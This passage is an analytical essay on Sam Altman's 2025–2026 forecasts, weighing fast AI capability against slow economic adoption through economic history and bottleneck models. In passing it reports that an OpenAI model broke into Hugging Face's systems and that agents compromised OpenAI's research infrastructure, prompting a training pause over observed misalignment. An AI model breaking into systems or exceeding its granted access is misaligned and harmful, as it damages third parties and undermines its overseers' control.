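The most serious objection is that blaming habit excuses a product that is not good enough, since any business with too few customers could say the same. In the week before the interview appeared, Dario Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises. Gizmodo listed other barriers that have little to do with habit, including high costs for customers, protests against data centres and fear of models that break into other companies' systems.

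Altman's best reply is that he explicitly blamed the product. Gizmodo's article does not mention this, and a reader who knows only the sentences about inertia will think he blamed OpenAI less than he did. But he conceded only that nobody has found the right way to present AI to people, and he exempted the underlying technology. He did not say that agents make too many mistakes or cost too much, which a dissatisfied customer would be more likely to complain about.

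Altman's own example helps a little in deciding between the explanations. He can easily afford Codex, knows how to use it, and has every reason to want it to succeed, so none of the barriers on Gizmodo's list can explain why he still answers his email by hand. The remaining explanations are habit, the product's design, its lack of context, and a sensible doubt about the quality of its work, and his example doesn't show which of these apply. Because the barriers on Gizmodo's list don't affect him, his example also shows almost nothing about how much price or distrust matters to everyone else.

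New firms offer a better test because they have no old routines to give up. If habit is the main obstacle, they should adopt AI quickly and keep using it. If the tools do poor work, new firms should be disappointed too. Altman's July remarks about very young startups that build at great speed fit the habit explanation. But he chose those examples himself, and a firm with few customers can tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous for a hospital or a bank.

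The reason people don't use agents also matters for judging Altman's July remark. If they are attached to their inboxes or find the software confusing, AI could be advancing as fast as he said in July while offices barely change. If the agents cannot reliably do the work, slow adoption is evidence against any claim that AI can already do most of what office workers do. It would still be weak evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics or AI research, where the people using the models are specialists who can check the results.

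## Altman's other forecasts, before and since

In August, Altman described only one failed forecast, the one about GPT-4. He and OpenAI had made many other forecasts, some with dates. The table lists the main ones since January 2025.

| Made | Forecast | About | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The first agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Both | Half right: agents arrived, but the effect on companies was late |
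| June 2025 | Systems that reach novel insights, in 2026 | Capability | Right |
| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world, in 2027 | Capability | Not yet due |
| June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs will go | Economy | No date given |
| October 2025 | An AI research intern by September 2026 | Capability | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| October 2025 | A true AI researcher by March 2028 | Capability | Not yet due |
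| July 2026 | AGI is very close | Capability | No date given |
| August 2026 | A record boom in small businesses is about to begin | Economy | No date given |
| December 2026 | Prices will fall widely, and GDP may fall too | Economy | No date given |

Most of Altman's capability forecasts have dates. His only dated forecast about the economy is the one from January 2025, and its economic half was wrong. This makes the August admission harder to check than it sounds, because he had rarely committed himself to the kind of timeline he now called too ambitious. He did not become more precise afterwards. In an October interview, he again forecast disruption, explaining why businesses must adapt as personal agents replace web forms and mobile apps (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*).

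### Agents, insights and an intern

In a blog post in January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Later that month, he denied viral rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

By June he considered the first half of the forecast fulfilled. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had brought agents able to do "real cognitive work", and that writing computer code would never be the same. The effect on companies took longer, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a set of internal measurements from 6 September, reports that the company's median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more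 than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If agents had changed the median researcher's work so little by the start of 2026 at the company that makes them, they are unlikely to have changed the output of companies in general by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's researchers presumably had old habits too, yet they changed how they worked within about eight months. So habit probably wasn't their main obstacle in 2025, and that year's agents may not have been good enough. This supports the suspicion that some of the delay Altman attributed to inertia was really time the technology needed. But these researchers are an unusual group, because they build the tools, understand their faults and presumably don't pay for them.

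Altman's forecast that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" was more accurate. In September, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he had not expected that result so soon. In December he said that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen in January what the models would achieve by year's end. His expectations for mathematics had been too cautious, the opposite of the mistake he admitted in August.

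Altman may have pushed back his forecast for robots without mentioning it. In the essay, he wrote that robots that can do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. In July 2026, he expected a breakthrough with the public, like the release of ChatGPT, in two to three years (2028 or 2029), when ordinary people could give a robot an instruction and watch it do the job. He might instead have meant that capable robots would arrive first and reach the public a year or two later.

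OpenAI announced its most specific targets on a livestream in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman saying "We think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information credited the prediction to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and described it as something the company expected. Calling the targets plausible is a weaker claim than expecting to meet them, and missing the dates would not prove it wrong.

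The first target was due in September 2026, and OpenAI announced that it had met it. The company defined a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and announced the result. Fortune (2026) likewise noted that OpenAI had succeeded "according to its own metrics".

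That is a fair complaint about the procedure, but the result is believable because the standard is low, since an intern can need a lot of help. OpenAI admitted that agents still need a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 2028 target is harder because an AI researcher would have to do much of what people at OpenAI still do, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

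When Altman said in July that the world was in the singularity, his company's 2028 target for a true AI researcher was still 20 months away, and even that researcher was supposed to work under human supervision. So he can hardly have meant that AI was already designing its successors by itself.

### Jobs

Altman's forecasts about jobs have become milder, though not steadily. In the June 2025 essay he expected "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but he also expected the world to grow richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford.

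In January 2026 he gave an example from his own company. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (Gairola, 2026) reported that OpenAI would add staff much more slowly because AI lets each employee do more. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* (Tangermann) connected the same announcement with a shortage of money, noting that a month earlier Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. Both explanations may be true, but a company that needs to save money and sells a labour-saving product has an obvious reason to prefer the AI explanation.

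In March, Lichtenberg reported from the BlackRock summit that Altman had admitted AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital. By late July, Altman was saying he was not at all a jobs doomsayer. He gave three reasons: AI's abilities are extremely uneven, people's skills complement AI's, and people strongly prefer dealing with other people.

The last of these was not new. The 2025 essay already described people as "hard-wired to care about other people" and called this a lasting advantage over machines. The first reason, uneven ability, is more interesting because it is a fact about the technology. If AI is brilliant at one part of a job and useless at the next, an employer may keep the worker without being attached to old habits. Altman cited this limit on AI's capabilities in July to explain why jobs survive, but left it out in August when he explained why disruption was late.

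### AGI, a breakout and a pause

On 28 July, three days after the Relentless episode, the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best* released an interview with Altman. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, which includes a Chinese transcript, he called AGI very close. He said it had become hard to name things that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 could not do, but that the model could not keep learning as it worked or carry out complex physical tasks by itself.

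Within three days, listeners could hear Altman say that the singularity had begun and that AGI had not quite arrived. Forecasts usually put AGI first. Kurzweil, for example, put human-level AI 16 years before the Singularity. The two interviews are consistent only if Altman used "singularity" to mean a period that can begin before AGI, and the wording of the July remark suggests that he did.

When Fortune asked Altman in September about the definition of AGI, he accepted the interviewer's definition but warned that worrying about the exact label can make people "lose the magnitude of what's happening". That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to take AI seriously, but it makes his own forecasts harder to grade, because whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined.

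In the 28 July interview, Altman also discussed the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He said that if capabilities kept advancing at that rate, the industry might have to slow down so that society had time to adapt. He insisted that a slowdown must not look like collusion between the laboratories or an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training the model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to "pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed.

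TechCrunch treated this as a change of heart in someone who had spent years pushing AI forward. The hosts of its podcast wondered whether the industry was prepared to slow down or was just spooked. They also thought sloppy security was as much to blame for the breach as the model.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, on the newest models meant for release. Other research continued. OpenAI had already shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Relentless episode therefore came out five days into the disruption, though Altman may have recorded it earlier. Altman told Alex Heath of Time "I think it is a good time to slow down", in an interview summarised in Techmeme's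 *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. His reason was a collection of research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models that did not do what their makers intended.

The August interview about timelines appeared five days after this announcement, but "too ambitious on timelines" probably didn't refer to OpenAI's own delays. Altman blamed the economy's inertia, and a two-week pause cannot explain a disappointment that began in 2023. OpenAI had also paused because of what its models had done, not because they had stopped improving.

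Restricting work on one model, Astra, did not slow OpenAI's research much overall. On 7 August, OpenAI found signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted work on it further. The computing power assigned to the most advanced training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But researchers moved most of their work to other models, and OpenAI calculated that this offset about 85% of the drop.

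### Faster revenue and a slower economy

Another remark from the 28 July interview is harder to reconcile with what Altman said in August. He recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI worried most that demand would not arrive in time to pay for the computing power it was buying. As insurance, the company expanded into consumer apps and media, which could use the chips if revenue grew slowly. In July 2026 he found that worry absurd, because the industry's revenue had risen more steeply than anyone expected, and he even thought OpenAI had bet too little. Less than four weeks later, he said that everyone had been too ambitious because the economy changes so slowly.

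Altman did not contradict himself, because revenue and disruption are different things. Revenue is what customers pay for AI, while the disruption he had expected after GPT-4 was customers leaving their old suppliers. A retailer that buys an AI coding service and keeps its existing accounting software adds to the AI industry's revenue without dropping any supplier.

A small number of heavy users can also produce a great deal of revenue. At $600 a day, the rate for OpenAI's median researcher, one person would use about $150,000 of computing in a working year of 250 days. A hundred thousand such customers, fewer than one in a thousand American workers, would bring in $15 billion. That is well over half of the roughly $25 billion that Windows Central gives as OpenAI's revenue for 2026. Most customers surely spend far less, but an AI company's sales can grow quickly while most offices stay as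 they were.

Altman also formed the two expectations at different times. In 2023 he thought disruption would follow GPT-4 very quickly, and that forecast failed. By early 2025 he was worried enough about slow demand to insure against it, and revenue then surprised him by exceeding this more pessimistic expectation.

Some tension remains, because spending on AI is a form of adoption, and Altman says it happened faster than expected. He therefore has to qualify any claim that the economy has been slow to take up AI, though he can still say that it has been slow to give up what it had before. The latter claim is narrower than the headlines about his August remark suggested, but it fits the examples he gave then.

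### "On the eve" in December

On 6 December 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an interview with Altman on its podcast, *The a16z Show*. Stanciuc reported that Altman told the hosts "the SF crowd", meaning the AI community in San Francisco, "is right that we are on the eve of the singularity".

The December remark contradicts July's more directly than anything he said in August does. The August remark was about how quickly customers change, while "in" and "on the eve of" describe two different positions in relation to the singularity. The order makes the contradiction worse. In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, in July 2026 he placed it in the singularity, and in December he placed it just before the singularity. The boundary may well be vague, but someone who has said that humanity crossed it should not later say that humanity is still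 approaching it.

The two remarks can both be true only if Altman used "singularity" in different senses. The July remark is defensible if the word means a period in which AI greatly speeds up discovery, but then "eve" is wrong. If it means full recursive self-improvement, "eve" may be right and the July remark was premature. Altman seems to have been closer to the second sense in December, since he described full self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed.

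He wasn't consistent about it even within the interview. "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" he asked, and wondered what daily life would be like "now that AI can do discovery at this incredible rate". In one Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he also says that the strangest thing about living through the singularity so far is how odd time has come to feel, which implies that the singularity has already begun. But in a second translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he speaks there only of being in the middle of a great upheaval, so the first translation's wording is weak evidence. Most likely, Altman used "singularity" casually on both occasions and borrowed "eve" from other people. If so, he didn't change his mind, but neither remark is a reliable guide to what stage AI has reached.

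His remarks about prediction are more informative. He said that people in 2000 could forecast 2020 fairly accurately, and that in 2020 they could still roughly make out 2025, but that now he could not say anything with confidence even about 2029. His account of the past is doubtful, because in his 2025 essay he had asked readers to think how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, which implies that people then had not seen it coming. But if his account of the present is sincere, it brings him nearer to Vinge, who considered the loss of the ability to predict central to the singularity. In July, Altman had said much less about this loss.

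He also doubted anyone who says superintelligence will arrive next year and also claims to know what will then happen to the economy. This separates the two kinds of timeline more clearly than he had in August, since on this view even a correct date for superintelligence would not reveal its economic effects. The standard is awkward for Altman because in the same conversation he predicted, without giving a date, that AI would push down prices on a large scale and leave society far richer. He added that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, might fall.

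The last prediction sounds strange but can make sense. If the price of a contract falls from $500 to $5 and people buy fewer than a hundred times as many, total spending on contracts falls, even if everybody has as many as before. Statisticians try to adjust for falling prices, so the drop should appear mainly in the unadjusted figures. But hardly any GDP figure could count against the forecast, because growth and decline would both be taken as signs that AI was making people richer.

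Altman's answer to a question about speed fits his August remarks much better. He said the central difficulty was a mismatch between machines, which develop on machine time, and people, who still live on human time. This is close to the distinction between capability and adoption. In August he had welcomed slow change because it would make the transition smoother. By December he feared that machines might be developing too fast for people to keep up, and he wanted common limits on how fast and how far self-improvement goes. He said he reached this conclusion with regret, because he naturally favours faster technology.

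He did not think people would struggle to learn the new tools. He said a child, or an 85-year-old who has never used AI, can very quickly do impressive things with ChatGPT's voice mode. This doesn't conflict with the story of his inbox, because it is easier to learn a new tool than to stop using an old one.

### What Altman stood to gain

An obvious criticism of these statements is that Altman says whatever suits the moment. He announced the singularity while his company was preparing to sell shares, praised slow change when the public was frightened, and called for limits as governments considered regulation. The call for limits came on 30 November, when he wrote that "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked this by remarking that it was a pity nobody was in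 a position to do something about it.

Altman has an incentive to sound optimistic because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of capital. The Information was already discussing a share listing in 2026 when it covered the company's $100 billion funding round, and OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June. Investors want to hear that the company's technology is advancing quickly and that customers are paying, and Altman told them both in July.

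He also faces public hostility, which gives him good reason to describe the coming change as gradual. In the 28 July interview, the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, asked why people seem to hate giant data centres, and Altman said he had been thinking about organising visits to one. In December he went further and criticised the industry's whole message. He thought AI companies had in effect asked people to live like contented pets, giving up their freedom and their say over the future in return for material plenty. He called this a mistake in direction as well as in communication.

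Regulation gives him mixed incentives. Rules that every laboratory must follow would stop OpenAI's rivals from overtaking it while it was being careful, and might be hard for smaller competitors to meet, but they would also restrict OpenAI. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported his view that the shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Such confidence is valuable to a company about to sell shares, so even admitting the downsides may have served OpenAI's interests.

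The charge would fit almost anything Altman could have said about AI in 2026. Predicting fast progress attracts investors, predicting slow change reassures the public, and warning of danger justifies rules that might help OpenAI. The charge therefore can't be used to tell which of his actual remarks were insincere.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence of what he believes. Altman's remark that AI's slow spread was "mostly a product failure" qualifies, because OpenAI makes the products. His regret at having bought too little computing power is weaker evidence, since it also suggests to investors that demand is strong. The training pause did go against OpenAI's interests, though less than the word "pause" suggests. Some of Altman's colleagues also went at least as far in public. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports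 that Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, thought no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman reposted Pachocki's essay and called it important. If the concern was only public relations, Pachocki had joined in at some risk to the company's plans.

Altman appears to have distinguished between capability and adoption before August, which is evidence against the more specific charge that he invented the distinction that month to excuse a missed forecast. In the 2025 essay he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that society probably would not adopt a new social contract all at once. If his recollection is accurate, OpenAI had already spent money in 2025 on the possibility that demand would lag behind its models. On 28 July he had also suggested slowing AI so that society could catch up, which makes sense only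 if the two move at different speeds.

But the essay also contains optimism that he later gave up. He predicted that people would "assimilate new tools quickly" and wrote that society "adapts quickly". He already distinguished technological progress from society's adaptation to it. By August 2026 he had revised his estimate of how fast society adapts, which is an ordinary correction, but not his view of the technology.

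His motives can explain why he talked about inertia in one interview and the singularity in another, but they are not evidence of whether office workers cling to old software or whether AI is speeding up research. Some of his claims will face a stricter test if the listing goes ahead, because OpenAI will have to publish a prospectus and investors can sue over false statements in it.

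## Whether fast capability and slow adoption can go together

In July, Altman may have used "singularity" in the classical sense or to mean a gradual period. His "timelines" in August may have been about capability or about disruption. In all four combinations, the remarks contradict each other only if a further premise is true.

| "Singularity" in July | "Timelines" in August | Can both remarks be true? | Premise a contradiction would need |
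|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Disruption | Yes, easily | The gradual period cannot begin until most firms have changed how they work |
| Gradual | Capability | Yes, if AI came late but has come | The abilities he announced in July were still missing in August |
| Classical | Disruption | Yes, if the economy takes time to react | Self-improving AI would change the economy almost at once |
| Classical | Capability | Only if AI sped up very recently | AI was still progressing more slowly in August than Altman had expected |

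A gradual singularity in which disruption comes late fits the two interviews best. In July, Altman placed most of the benefits in the future and did not say that ordinary work must change before a singularity can begin, though someone else could insist on that condition. The remarks still agree if he was talking about capability in August, because in that interview he described the best models as roughly level with the cleverest people.

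The two remarks are harder to reconcile if "singularity" has its classical sense. Machines that outrun human understanding should arrive earlier than people expect. If someone who sees a laboratory's internal plans keeps finding that the machines progress more slowly than he expected, he can evidently keep up with them. Both remarks could still be true if the disappointing years came first and the runaway progress began shortly before July, but that requires specific timing.

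If readers combine the definition that ABC News used in July with what Altman said about customers in August, they get a classical singularity with late disruption. Whether that combination makes sense depends on how quickly a self-improving machine would change ordinary work. If it would take a few weeks, the economy's inertia in August is evidence that no such machine existed in July, but if it would take ten years, that inertia isn't evidence either way. Economists were studying delays of this kind long before AI.

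### New motors on old shafts

The best-known study of such a delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay by the economist Paul David. By then, American firms had been buying computers for years with little visible effect on productivity, and David compared the computer with the electric motor. The light bulb dates from 1879, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

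Factory layout explains much of the wait. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had stood, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved between 1880 and 1930 to separate motors on individual machines. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. According to Devine, the energy savings mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same labour and equipment.

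American manufacturing productivity did not soar until the 1920s. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* attributes the delay partly to owners who did not want to scrap working equipment and perhaps could not imagine a factory organised differently. It also notes that mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable in the meantime, and that limits on immigration made workers more expensive. The forty-year delay was therefore partly due to the technology still improving, and the same may be true of the three years after GPT-4.

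Steam power also took time to produce economic gains. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, in part because the industries using steam were at first a small share of the economy. If an industry that produces 4% of national output doubles its productivity, national output rises by only about 4%. AI could likewise transform mathematics and programming while barely raising national output.

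The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why productivity may even seem to fall first. A firm that adopts a new technology uses staff time to redesign procedures and retrain people. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't record it as one. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures for a year. It sells 10% less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 return to their usual jobs and each produces 30% more than before the redesign. Measured productivity rises by 44%, from 90% to 130% of its original level, although the real gain is 30%. The dip and rise look like a J on a graph, so the pattern is called the "productivity J-curve".

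The theory makes weak figures hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the absence of economy-wide effects from AI is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and slow integration alone. Telling them apart would require checking whether people inside firms are redesigning how they work. Altman's inbox story is a case of slow integration, since he kept his old routine and invested nothing in a new one.

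### From a model to a changed workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan separates four stages and gives an example of each. Researchers develop methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Companies turn these into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then try the products, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt, which in this example could mean extremely personalised software.

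Each stage can go only so fast, and speeding up the first does not remove the limits on the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly." They therefore told readers not to adopt their view because a new model was disappointing, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Altman's position in August was close to theirs, although he had reached it through a failed forecast.

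Narayanan and Kapoor describe a wider range of obstacles than Altman, who talked about habits, suppliers and badly designed products. They also stress changes that no single user or company can make. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

Law has the same problem. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three bottlenecks between better AI and cheaper help for clients, starting with rules on who may practise law. The guide also points out that competition can cancel the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each has to answer twice as many, and neither client is better off. Lawyers can therefore adopt AI thoroughly without disruption following.

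The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but it diffuses only when they use it for something that matters. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. When people had to save up for a computer, they had years to get used to the idea of the internet. Now everyone with an account has to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it, so adoption feels faster than it is, even when most people decide not to.

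Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and it yields few dated predictions that could fail. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. This reasoning is sound, but it does not undermine Altman's August remark, which depends only on the effects starting gradually.

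In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers are an exception, because they can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need any customer to adopt them first. Slow adoption therefore delays most of AI's benefits but only some of its dangers, so Altman's gratitude for inertia makes sense only for the changes that inertia can slow.

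### What the slowest task allows

A step that AI cannot speed up limits a whole economy much as a fixed training run limits a laboratory. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is roughly a task without which the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless more and more of the task is done or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power were unlimited, people would keep their place in the economy only if at least one of these tasks could not be automated at any price, which is a strong assumption. With limited computing power, it is enough for automating the task to be too expensive.

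*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the ceiling that human bottlenecks put on research:

R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

R is the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing power. L is its human research labour, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI can do 90% of them, the formula gives ten times what people could do alone, because all the researchers can move to the remaining 10%. At 99%, it gives a hundred times. At σ = 0.5, where tasks can partly replace one another, it gives 100 times if AI can do 90% of tasks and 10,000 times if it can do 99%.

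These ceilings are much higher than the word "bottleneck" suggests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI's work is the ultimate weak link, and that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the last 1% "bottlenecks the singularity." That is right if "singularity" has its mathematical meaning of infinite growth. But the last 1% would still allow up to a hundredfold increase in research, which would feel like a singularity to anyone living through it.

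Even when AI does nearly all the work, real economies reach such ceilings slowly, because people have to move to the tasks that remain. A clerk who has entered invoices for 20 years may not be able to audit an AI's accounts next month. If nobody moves, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating the other 99% of tasks adds nothing to output.

Bottlenecks also make the past a poor guide to the pace of later change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who found that automation produces explosive growth only once every bottleneck is gone. Output may therefore grow little through years of progress, then rise sharply when the last bottleneck is removed. Altman's observation that the economy hardly changed after GPT-4 is compatible with a sudden change later.

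### Workers, newcomers and old suppliers

The main weakness of the historical argument is that electric motors replaced engines, not the people who worked around them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some researchers expect AI systems that work as "drop-in remote workers". Such a system would read the same messages, use the same software and join the same calls as an employee. An employer would need to reorganise about as much as for a new recruit, without the refitting that electric motors required.

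In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that a lawyer can consult it much like a paralegal, and a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. On this view, the keenest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor studied matter less than they think.

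That is a good reason to expect individuals to pick up AI quickly, but a weaker reason to expect AI to take over whole jobs quickly. A doctor who consults a chatbot still signs the prescription and is liable for it. If a system took over the whole job, somebody would have to accept that liability. A drop-in AI worker would also lack context, the problem Altman described, unless it could keep learning on the job, which OpenAI's models could not do in July.

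Old firms may not need to change if new ones replace them. Investors argued about this in February 2026, after Citrini, a research firm, published a widely read scenario of rapid job losses. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that Citrini had confused recursive technology with recursive adoption (Fortune, 2026). It argued that AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate, but that firms would adopt it slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining customers gained less from it.

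*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, accepted the S-curve but asked why slow firms should survive. If newcomers use AI far better, they could take a large share of the market while employing few people. For example, if 5% of workers were in firms with five times the output per worker of other firms, those firms would account for about 21% of output. A survey of workers would show little change even though about a fifth of the market had shifted to those firms. The post offers little evidence beyond one impressive data visualisation, and its author is openly unsure. Still, it shows that low use among workers does not by itself rule out disruption. Lütke's prediction about an AI-native Shopify relied on the same idea.

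Newcomers still have to win customers, who already have contracts. In the example that follows, the contracts are invented, but the rate of AI progress comes from recent tests. In those tests, AI's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in one year (3.3 doublings) and about a thousandfold in three years (ten doublings).

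Suppose all customers in a software market have three-year contracts of equal value, with renewal dates spread evenly. Then a third of the market comes up for renewal each year.

| Customers who switch at renewal | Share of market that moves in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | About 7% | 20% |
| Four in five | About 27% | 80% |
| All | About 33% | 100% |

AI's time horizon grows tenfold in the first year in every row. A longer time horizon does not automatically make a product more attractive, but suppose it raises the switching rate from 20% to 80%. Four times as much of the market then moves, but better AI can add very little after that because the rate cannot exceed 100%. A better product can reduce customers' reluctance to switch, but it mostly can't change the schedule on which they choose products.

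Customers could also switch before their contracts end. They owe the old fee either way, so switching early makes sense only if the new product is worth paying for on top of it. If contract end dates are evenly spread, the average customer has 18 months left. If the new product costs $100,000 a year, using it for those 18 months costs an extra $150,000. A customer who would save $40,000 a year in staff time would save only $60,000 over that period and should wait. One who would save $400,000 a year would save $600,000 and should switch now. Customers can therefore have reason to adopt AI before their contracts end, but only if it is worth much more than the old product.

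The example also tests Altman's explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than three years before the August interview, so every contract in the example would have come up for renewal at least once. Contract dates alone could not explain why the old suppliers survived. Either customers could have switched but were too attached to their tools, or the alternatives were not good enough, or the old suppliers had added AI to their own products. In the last case, customers would have adopted AI without disrupting anyone, and Altman's forecast would have failed for a reason that has little to do with inertia.

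### A loop that needs few customers

The opposing case is strongest inside the laboratories, where AI can speed up AI research even if accountants and hospitals change nothing. The AI Futures Project argues that concerns about slow diffusion are much weaker there, because the laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their latest models. It quotes Altman saying that faster AI research may be the most significant use of advanced AI. Outside customers matter to this research mainly because they help pay for it.

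MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that an intelligence explosion might set off a technology explosion and then an industrial one, compressing a century of progress into a decade. Even with progress this fast, they expect human institutions to speed up less than technology does. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three feedback loops that a true AI worker could start, but leaves open whether and when such a worker will be ready.

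The loop has its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power, including the experiments that test new ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for their experiments does not, each extra researcher adds less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that cleverer models raise the ceiling on research, but the laboratory approaches that ceiling only by running more AI researchers. Greater efficiency allows this by making them cheaper to run.

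Narayanan and Kapoor think the decisive limits lie outside the laboratory, because AI will have to learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since each round of learning on public roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the machines needed, and future machines may need less. This is a fair point about learning, but some experiments are slow in themselves, such as a five-year drug trial, which even very clever researchers could not speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

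In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if firms deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The three contributors from the AI 2027 side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

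Both sides had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That was too cautious, at least in mathematics, since OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. AI had advanced faster than even the most optimistic signatories had been willing to predict, which suggests that the period of gradual adoption could be shorter than the statement implies.

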